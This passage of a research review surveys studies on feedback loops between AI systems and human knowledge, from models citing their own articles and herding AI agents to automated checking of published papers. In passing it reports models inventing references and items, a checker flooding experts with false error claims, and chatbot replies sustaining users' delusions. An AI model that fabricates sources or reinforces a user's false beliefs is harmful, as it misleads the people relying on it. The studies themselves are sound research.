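This happened because the model relied heavily on its own article. It cited its own articles about four times as often as other AI-written pages and five times as often as human-written ones. Its articles also answered the question more directly, but among pages that an AI grader had given top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited its own almost three times as often. It may be responding to its own style or to reasoning that matches its own. Druck and Smith could not tell which, because they never tested an article in the model's style that reached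 a different conclusion.

Luck partly determined which answer survived. Nine runs of the question about streamers ended with different lists, much as the same song did well in some Music Lab worlds and badly in others. In a simulation about the best video games, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at first and in none by the tenth round.

The simulations measured variety and similarity, not truth, and they left out factual questions because good answers to the same factual question should agree. They also added no new human-written pages. Such pages might slow or prevent collapse, just as fresh data can limit model collapse in training.

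In one part of the study, which examined a live system, Druck and Smith used an AI-text detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions. It classified 38.9% of the pages as at least partly AI-written in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. These figures depend on the detector and on the questions, which were mostly comparisons of products and similar things. They also don't show that collapse is under way, because about 40% of the original pages in the replacement simulation were AI-written too, and the answers to most questions still varied until the model's own articles were introduced.

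### Citing papers that are already well known

Scientists also use language models to find and cite papers, so a preference for famous work in these models could strengthen citation cascades. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to write replacements citing real papers. The models worked from the surrounding text and could not have seen the published papers in training.

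The models typically chose papers cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as those the human authors had chosen for the same purpose, depending on the model. The gap was much smaller for critical citations, where two models chose less-cited papers than people did. For these citations, the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people's.

The models were also less critical, disputing the cited work or contrasting it with the citing paper's own in 11% to 17% of citations, compared with 19% for people. Where the human sentence was critical, the models wrote a supportive one in 12% to 31% of cases. Giving one model live web search barely changed its tone. Less critical citations could make it harder for readers to learn of failed replications, which papers already rarely mention.

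The models may widen the search in one respect. People cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7% to 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues could trace through co-author networks, compared with under 2% for every model. The lower rate could limit the kind of selective self-citation that Greenberg found.

The popularity gap could be somewhat exaggerated. Liu and colleagues had to exclude between 18% and 60% of the models' references because they matched no record in the database, in part because models invent references. If models garble obscure papers more often than famous ones, the remaining references will look too popular. The comparison also can't show whether models choose papers because they are famous or because famous papers suit the sentence better.

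Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested how prestige affects which papers models recommend. They gave eight models 250 questions about computer science, each with ten papers to choose from. They swapped the authors, journals or conferences, and citation counts between high- and low-prestige papers while keeping titles and abstracts the same. The models changed their recommendation in 39% of cases, and the three leading commercial models in the test did so in 22% to 27%.

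Some of those changes were probably due to chance, because the models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same question. The swap also doesn't show that the models favor prestige, since only 41% of the changes moved toward a more prestigious paper. In a better test, which gave middling papers inflated credentials, models chose those papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. Two of the leading models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose them slightly less often than chance.

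The evidence that credentials affect recommendations is stronger than the evidence that they reliably make current models favor prestigious papers. In a pilot with three small models, the journal or conference mattered most and the citation count much less, so a preference for highly cited papers may partly be a preference for where they were published.

Models' explanations are a poor way to detect the influence of prestige. When Jinadu and colleagues firmly told models to ignore prestige, mentions of it in their explanations fell from 32% to 8%, but the share of recommendations that changed after a swap fell only from 44% to 31%.

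Both studies were offline experiments that measured which papers models chose. They did not test whether the papers' claims were true, nor did they track what scientists later cited.

### Recommendations that become training data

Recommender systems, which suggest films, books or restaurants, form another loop when they learn from choices that their own suggestions influenced. Park, Lee and Lee (2026) simulated this loop in *EchoTrace*, using records from MovieLens, Amazon and Yelp. They tested a language model in three roles: adding invented user choices to the data, writing profiles of users and items, and recommending items directly. In the main version, simulated users accepted every recommendation, and the system retrained on those choices in each of five periods.

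The first two uses made recommendations favour popular items more than people's real choices did, and this generally grew over time. The profiles were often wrong. On MovieLens, 93% of the occupations the model assigned to users did not match the records, and it labelled many users as film critics, a category the dataset doesn't contain. Repeating the cycle did not correct these errors. When the model recommended items directly, 4% to 13% of the items it suggested did not exist.

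Park and colleagues also looked at which item in a user's history the model weighted most when making a recommendation. For 86% to 92% of users, it was an item the system had recommended earlier. They interpret this as self-reinforcement, but it may partly reflect how many such items the history contained. When real choices replaced half of the accepted recommendations, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%. This result also comes from OPT-6.7B, a small, old model, so it may not apply to current systems.

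Learning from users' real choices made recommendations more accurate. By the fifth period on MovieLens, the system that recommended items directly found up to 6% fewer of the films users actually went on to choose if it learned only from its own recommendations, but 24% more if half of what it learned from was real choices. The simulation measured popularity, invented details and the match with users' choices, but didn't test factual claims about the world. Its users also couldn't turn down a bad recommendation, whereas Music Lab's listeners could play a popular song and decide not to download it.

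## Experiments with groups of AI agents and their users

In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues reported repeating Music Lab, the online song market described earlier, with 168,480 AI agents built on 13 language models. Unlike EchoTrace's simulated users, these agents could say no.

Each agent was a language model prompted with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles of 48 songs, which the team had newly generated so that they would not be in any model's training data. It picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

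Each of the 13 models populated 17 separate worlds:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order without any counts.
- In eight weak-influence worlds, 720 agents each saw the counts, with the titles in random order.
- In eight strong-influence worlds, 720 agents each saw the counts, with the most recommended titles at the top.

The team measured a song's appeal to that model by its share of recommendations in the independent world. They then calculated each influence world's divergence from the independent one as the sum of p × log(p/q) over all 48 songs, where p is a song's share in the influence world and q is its share in the independent one. The divergence is zero when the shares match. Unpredictability, as in the original Music Lab, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds of the same kind. To measure self-correction, the team compared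 each half of a world's recommendations with the songs' appeal, as van de Rijt had done with the Music Lab downloads.

### How far the agents followed the counts

Showing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from its independent choices. Mean divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios overstate the gap, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in shares. For example, if two songs would split the recommendations evenly without counts, a shift to 60–40 gives a divergence of 0.02. A shift three times as large, to 80–20, gives a divergence of 0.19, which is nearly ten times as high.

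All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, and ten of them were also more unpredictable than people under strong influence. Sorting the titles by popularity increased both divergence and unpredictability in 12 of the 13 models. This is cleaner evidence about ranking than the original Music Lab provided, because the Music Lab's two experiments used different groups of people.

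More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's divergence with its score on an index of coding, reasoning and other tasks. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second correlation could be due to chance. Models that reason in steps before answering also diverged much less than the others. The table shows how closely songs' shares under strong influence matched two possible predictors.

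| Population | Capability score | Correlation with the songs' appeal | Correlation between the first 30 participants' choices and later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

In the Gemma worlds, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the outcome. GPT-4o was an exception to the trend, since it followed appeal more closely than GPT-5 nano despite a lower score. The two strongest models in the table also followed appeal more closely than people did. This may be partly because the models' preferences were more lopsided to begin with. Even without counts, their recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were.

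### Whether the agents recovered

People corrected themselves in 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds that showed download counts. The rank correlation between downloads and appeal rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second under weak influence, and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The more capable models were harder to mislead, but they did not always recover when misled.

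A change near zero doesn't always mean a serious error persisted. GPT-5's recommendations stayed fairly close to its independent choices, so it had less to correct than Gemma did. The worlds were also fairly short, and Hashemi and colleagues caution that correction might come later in a longer sequence.

The way agents judged songs may explain why their results differed from people's. In the original Music Lab, the counts mainly seemed to affect which songs people tried. Hashemi and colleagues argue that popularity also made agents judge a song more favourably after reading it, which would weaken the independent judgement that correction depends on. When they let agents read 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased but did not disappear, with mean divergence under strong influence falling from 1.19 to 0.75.

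The comparison with people is loose because the agents judged different songs, read lyrics instead of hearing music, always picked four songs, and recommended songs instead of downloading them. Only a new experiment that gave people the agents' task could show how much of the difference in results comes from the participants being human.

Each population also used a single model, so its members had the same tendencies. A mixed group might herd less. More capable models than any of the 13 now exist, and the trend suggests that they would follow counts less on this task, but it doesn't show whether they would recover from a bad start.

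### Discussions with a right answer

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with discussions among three AI agents, built on fairly small models. The groups worked on the Wason task, a logic puzzle that, unlike Music Lab, has a right answer that a group could abandon during discussion. Players see four cards and a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", and choose which cards to turn over to test it. All participants answered alone before the discussion began.

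Discussion raised people's average score from 0.59 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect answer, and raised the average for every type of AI group by 0.02 to 0.12. But in the 543 AI groups whose members all started with the right answer, the average fell by about 0.1. When only one agent started with the right answer, the average rose, but about half of the groups finished below that agent's original score. Human groups lost a lone correct answer at least as often, though there were only 96 such groups.

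Agents moved toward their peers' answers more strongly than people did and settled on an answer sooner. Often, none of them mentioned a card that only one had chosen. A correct minority usually prevailed only if it stated its answer early and kept to it.

Hashemi and colleagues cite a test of 23 models in which measures that helped models resist mistaken peers generally made them less receptive to correct ones. Reasoning improved both resistance to mistaken peers and receptiveness to correct ones on questions that models could work out for themselves, but the trade-off remained on two other sets of questions.

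### Conventions and committed minorities

A group can also settle on one of several equally good options. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this in groups of agents, usually 24 to a group. Each group ran on one of four models from 2023 and 2024. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see only their own last five encounters, and their instructions didn't mention a larger group. Groups running on each of the four models still agreed on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the models.

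Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when single agents had no clear preference. In a version with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, consistent with chance. The bias appeared once agents had a history. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, agents chose M about 56% of the time overall, and this lead grew as they met others who already favoured M. Testing only a single agent without a history would not have revealed the bias.

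After a group had long agreed on one letter, the researchers added agents that always named the other. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Letters that tended to win in new groups were harder to replace. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents. Similar experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

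In the simple model of imitation and correction, enough informed dissenters could overturn a false claim. The letter experiments suggest that the number needed can depend heavily on what the group currently believes. They also show that a committed minority can succeed without any evidence, so the same persistence could rescue a true claim or establish a false one.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the rules made agreement almost automatic and that the models might have recognised the game from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that knowing the game would not tell an agent which letter to choose. When they questioned the models, every response described a game with a single partner. If agents had stuck with the first letter that worked, different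 pairs would have stayed on different letters. The reversals are the best evidence against a memorised strategy, because agents that knew only to keep a successful letter would not have switched.

### Bias that grows between people and AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested a loop in which an AI system learns from people and other people then learn from it. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

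The program exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If people had ignored the faces and answered at random, with a 53% chance of "more sad", the pictures would not help to predict their answers, so the best prediction would always be "more sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers with this slight bias, it did answer "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same bias, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

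Another 50 people then judged new sets, saw the program's answer to each one and could change their own. Before working with the program, they chose "more sad" 50% of the time. By the last block of trials, they chose it 61% of the time in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the program's answer to that set. When people took the program's place in the chain, the bias didn't grow.

The label "AI" made people more willing to change their answers. They did so in 33% of disagreements with the program and 11% of disagreements with another person. The rate was 32% when the researchers presented human answers as the program's, and 17% when they presented the program's answers as human.

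The same willingness to learn helps when the AI is right. In a second task, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with a program that always gave the correct figure reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they still gave their own answer first. A biased program influenced them just as much, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more. People may therefore fail to discount a biased source because they don't notice its effect.

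Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, people chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

These experiments followed the loop for only one cycle. Nobody retrained the program on the second group's more biased answers, so the results don't show whether the bias would keep growing. They also don't show how long the bias lasts after people stop using the system.

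### A model of lock-in between users and AI

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models what might happen if the loop kept running. In the model, one AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps taking noisy measurements, reports a current belief to the AI, and receives the AI's combined estimate. The AI gives each user's report a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value.

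Users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already reflects their own reports, and the AI treats those reports as independent of its earlier estimates. Both therefore count the same evidence repeatedly, like the naive diners in Eyster and Rabin's model.

Suppose that a piece of evidence has reached the AI. It passes to N − 1 users with weight λ₂, and each of them reports it back with weight λ₁. One round trip therefore multiplies its weight by

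(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is at most 1, new measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, and the group is certain to settle on a wrong number. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the weight of early evidence grows to almost seven times its original value in ten round trips. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and the weight falls to about an eighth of its original value over the same period.

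"Wrong" here means not exactly right. If 100 users start with independent measurements, most of their early errors cancel out, so the group may settle very close to the truth. The more serious problem is that the group keeps growing more confident and later measurements can no longer change its estimate. A large error could persist if the early measurements shared a mistake that later ones would have exposed.

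Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group, so a chatbot with millions of users may not meet the condition as easily as its user count suggests. They also acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that AI systems gain without learning from people, could pull users away from lock-in, but the equations include neither.

The team also simulated the loop with 100 agents built on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, another copy of the model combined all their opinions into one statement and presented it to them as an expert's view. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. Because these were contested opinions and the agents received no new evidence, the simulation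 shows how trust in a shared source can produce agreement, but not whether a false belief would survive contrary facts.

### Less variety in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in the conversations and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted diversity as high if two concepts drawn at random from users' messages usually came from distant branches. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

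If new versions of ChatGPT repeat people's recent ideas back to them, diversity should start to fall, or fall faster, when a new version arrives. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes that the team could study. Other measures were less consistent for one of the three. Over the whole period, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Among the heaviest 1% of users, all six measures were lower after more version changes, but only two of these differences were statistically significant.

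None of this measures false belief, because someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism mentions the same concepts as someone who insists that they do. Variety can even fall because people have dropped a false idea. The logs are therefore evidence that conversations narrowed, which could happen when people lock in an error or when they learn.

The timing doesn't establish that the feedback loop caused the drops either. Comparing trends just before and after a version change helps rule out slow influences, such as a gradual change in who used the site. But a new version may also differ in its style, what it refuses or which tasks it does well, and these differences all arrive on the same day. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies are well placed to run.

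Habit is another possible reason for reduced variety. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 users in the same logs and found that people settled into ways of wording their requests within a few sessions. This could make conversations more repetitive without changing anyone's beliefs, but it doesn't easily explain why the trend would change on the date of a version change. Zhu and colleagues also found that users experimented more with their wording after switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This seems to count against the lock-in hypothesis, although they studied wording rather than ideas, and users chose when to switch.

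Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, provide more direct evidence about false beliefs. They analysed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. People's messages had a strong but brief influence on the chatbots' replies, while the replies had a longer-lasting influence on the people. The chatbots' earlier replies also influenced their later ones, which tended to keep the delusions going over long stretches of conversation. Because the study included only people with a history of such thinking, it doesn't measure how often chatbots sustain false beliefs among ordinary users. It also followed individual conversations, so it doesn't show whether such beliefs spread from one user to another.

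## AI systems as checkers of published knowledge

People rarely retest published claims, because the work is slow and earns little credit. Language models can now do some of it cheaply, and in 2026 researchers used them to check thousands of papers.

Most of these checks are reproductions, which repeat the original analysis on the original data to see whether it gives the published numbers. Reproductions can expose mistakes in code and reporting. Unlike replications, which collect new data, they can't expose an unlucky sample, because repeating the analysis on that sample gives the same wrong answer.

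### Rerunning economics papers

Many economics journals require authors to publish a replication package containing the data and code behind their article. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun these packages and compare the output with the published results. It checked 4,452 packages from five leading journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78% of the total. Most earlier studies of this kind covered dozens or hundreds of articles.

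A discrepancy does not necessarily overturn a finding, since it may come from a typing error in a table or a newer version of the software. An article contains many numbers, and one mismatch is enough to flag it. If every article had 200 numbers and each had an independent 0.75% chance of a mismatch, 78% of articles would contain at least one, even though more than 99% of the numbers would match.

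Schwartz and colleagues take a match between the output and the article as a sign that the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly. A mismatch is harder to explain, because the error may be in the article, the package or the workflow. The team is still improving the workflow, so the counts may change, especially for appendices.

*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) recommends treating a discrepancy report as the start of a conversation in which authors explain what they did and reviewers judge whether the difference matters. It adds that a match can be misleading, because a model may have reached the published number by trial and error instead of following the article's method.

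Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much results depend on single observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Some of these changes may matter little, because a small shift in an estimate near zero is a large percentage change. A fall from 0.01 to −0.005, for example, is a change of 150%, while the same shift would change an estimate of 0.50 by only 3%.

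Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. The paper discloses this and states that Anthropic does not endorse the results. A company that sells language models benefits from evidence that they are useful, so it matters that outsiders can test the flags. The team describes the workflow as open-source and plans to release it.

Other automated checks have found fewer problems because they checked less of each article. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes a workflow that targeted up to three estimates from each of 92 studies. It succeeded for 87% of them and failed for the rest because of incomplete materials. An article can pass this test and still contain a mismatch outside the targeted estimates.

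Rerunning the authors' code also repeats any mistake in it. Suppose an article says it excluded everyone under 18, but the code excluded only those under 16. Rerunning the code would still reproduce the published numbers. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) built a system that could catch this, because its AI agents write new code from a description of the methods and never see the original code or results. Ordinary software then compares the new results with the published ones cell by cell, and the system looks for the cause of each difference.

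### Human teams at a psychology journal

The Institute for Replication, a research network, organised a similar effort with human teams. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that checked 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. The results depended heavily on where the teams started.

| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partly reproducible | Not reproducible |
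|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Authors had shared all the raw data in only 46.3% of cases, and the code for cleaning it in the same percentage. Cheaper checking won't help where these materials are missing. Clear instructions seemed to help a great deal. Starting from the final data, teams fully reproduced 87.5% of the packages with clear instructions and about half of the others. The groups were small, though, and authors who write clear instructions may also write better code.

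The teams found a coding or reporting error in about 63% of cases. In most of those cases, the errors were unlikely to change how anyone would read the results. About a quarter of all cases had a problem that could affect an estimate, its statistical significance or its interpretation.

This resembles an earlier result from economics and political science. Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, checked 110 papers and found coding errors in about 25%, not counting minor issues such as missing software packages. The three projects defined errors differently, but the two carried out by humans suggest that many of the 3,460 flagged economics articles have only small problems.

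At first, it was unclear whether AI would help check published knowledge. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), an experiment first reported in January 2025, researchers who used ChatGPT did no better than those who worked without it. Models have improved a great deal since then.

### Missed errors and false alarms

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured this improvement on economics papers with known errors. The first models that reasoned in steps found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one model found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

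The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error of a type the researchers had listed. Models missed more when a paper contained several errors. Their stated confidence was too unreliable to show which papers a person still needed to check.

A checker can find nearly every error and still waste people's time by flagging sound papers. If 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error and the checker finds 99 of them, the value of a flag depends on how many of the 900 sound papers the checker also flags.

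| Sound papers wrongly flagged | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 10% | 99 | 90 | 52% |
| 30% | 99 | 270 | 27% |

A dispute in astrophysics shows the harm that false alarms can do. A widely shared post in November 2026 said that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that the project screened about 50,000 papers for issues such as plagiarism and retractions but examined only 659 in detail. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the supposed errors in papers he knew.

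The first reported error on the list concerned a claim that simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, even though he had co-written one of the papers criticising it. The AI's proposed correction relied on a way of calibrating the measurements that specialists generally avoid. A few examples can't show how many of the 872 reported errors are false alarms, but Durrett complained that experts were now spending time fixing the AI's mistakes.

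The number of issues flagged is also a poor measure of how serious they are. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) cites an exercise by *The Economist* and Refine, a research-verification firm, that used 100 random papers accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models and a human reviewer flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

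### Counterexamples and machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, people can often confirm an AI system's objection without trusting the system. A counterexample, a case where a theorem's assumptions hold but its conclusion fails, refutes the theorem no matter who found it.

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real, but Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes it missed. A reader who is told that a lemma fails for n = 2, and why, can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

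In a larger search, the research group MathArena used the model GPT-6.1 Sol to look for counterexamples to the main theorems of recent papers. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician on the team, summarises the search in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September 2026. The second figure is only two papers, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop.

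Gehrunger thinks many authors now run an AI check before posting a paper. If so, this is a very efficient way to correct mistakes, because nobody has cited the paper yet and the author doesn't have to notify any readers.

Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove a theorem, but mathematicians can write the theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions and a few basic axioms. The test is the same whether a famous mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, and the author added no axioms and left no gaps, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a fault in the kernel or the computer.

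Lean can't check that a formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, a perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Suppose someone sets out to prove that no odd number above 1 is perfect, but forgets to exclude the number itself from its divisors. The statement becomes trivial, because the divisors of any such number n include 1 and n, which already add up to more than n. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of this statement, but the proof wouldn't show whether an odd perfect number exists. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, although they can skip the proof.

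Skipping the proof also has a drawback, because the kernel can accept a proof that nobody understands. Mathematicians then know that the theorem is true, but not why it is true or what else they could prove the same way.

Writing proofs in Lean also remains slow and expensive, and Castillo-Ramirez considers it more than most papers need. Outside mathematics, Lean can check only part of an argument. It can verify a theorem about a statistical method, but not whether survey respondents told the truth.

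### Whether detection leads to correction

Even in mathematics, people can know about an error for years without correcting the record. When Castillo-Ramirez asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check a paper he had co-written in 2023, it found a mistake in one of the proofs, though the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez writes that journals rarely publish corrections, so many errors are known only to specialists. He suggests that each paper have a public record listing reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them.

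The research network FORRT keeps a similar record in its library of replications. For each replication, a language model helps identify the original study, the outcome and the sentence that reports it. Two people then check every entry, and a project leader settles disagreements, as Weinerova and colleagues explain. The resulting search tool, *Has this study been replicated?*, covers more than 4,400 original findings and shows the passage that reports each outcome.

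Wikipedia articles that cite a study that failed to replicate usually don't mention the failed replication. To address this, FORRT has scheduled an online event for 9 December 2026, where volunteers will review articles its software has flagged and decide whether to add the missing replications.

The search tool mostly helps people who choose to use it. *FLoRA-Notify* (Wallrich, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that would instead notify preprint authors about replications of studies they cite. Preprint authors are a good group to notify because they can often still revise their papers before a journal publishes them.

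The trial is cluster-randomised, meaning it assigns whole groups rather than individuals to receive notices or not. This design helps when colleagues might pass a notice on, which would blur the difference between those who received one and those who didn't. FORRT lists a registered protocol and software for the trial, but no results.

An earlier trial, the Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot*, does something similar for retractions. It randomly divides retracted papers into two groups and emails researchers who have cited papers in one of them. Its main outcome is how often other papers cite the retracted ones over the next 12 months.

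Citation counts are a less suitable measure for failed replications. An author who learns of one may reasonably keep citing the original and add the replication, which helps readers but leaves the original's count unchanged. Measuring how many authors cite the replication would be more informative. In von Hippel's psychology sample, fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited the replication. If 60% of the remaining authors read a notice and a third of those added the replication, the share would rise to about 22%. That would be a large improvement, but most papers would still omit the replication.

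### When the writer and the checker share errors

A check is less informative when the same kind of model wrote the paper. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes three AI projects in economic theory, two of which separately reached the same central result. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the paper warns that they share the model's biases and aren't fully independent confirmations.

To see how much a blind spot shared by writer and checker can matter, suppose the checker misses 10% of ordinary errors by chance but misses every error that comes from the shared blind spot.

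| Errors from shared blind spots | Errors that survive one check | Errors that survive three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 28% | 20.1% |

Repeating the check with the same AI system removes nearly all the ordinary errors in a paper, but it can't remove errors that the system also makes. Three clean reports would make readers more confident, even though almost all the remaining errors would be ones the system can't find. Filters for training data have the same weakness when they share a model's mistakes.

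AI checkers don't approve everything that AI writes. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran one on 1,000 economics papers that AI systems had produced, and according to the *Economist* report that Cowen quotes, it found errors in every paper and severe errors in 842 of them. But this count leaves out any errors the checker missed, and a benchmark of known errors can't measure blind spots that nobody has noticed.

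Using a model from another company should help, as in the third *Theorist Toolbox* project, which paired Claude with OpenAI's Codex. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may still share some errors. The results of the safest checks, such as running the code or passing a proof to Lean's kernel, don't depend on a model's judgement. No such check exists for whether an astrophysics paper overstates its agreement with observations.

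Shared errors may also explain part of the drop that MathArena found. Gehrunger notes that recent papers contain more AI-written arguments, where errors may be harder for a model to spot. Even if authors are fixing more mistakes, those who check their drafts with a similar model will mainly remove the errors that GPT-6.1 Sol would have found. If 6% of papers once had major errors that the model could detect and another 4% had errors that it couldn't, checking before posting might cut the first figure to 1.5% and leave the second at 4%. Specialists could test for this by examining a random sample of the papers in which the model found nothing.
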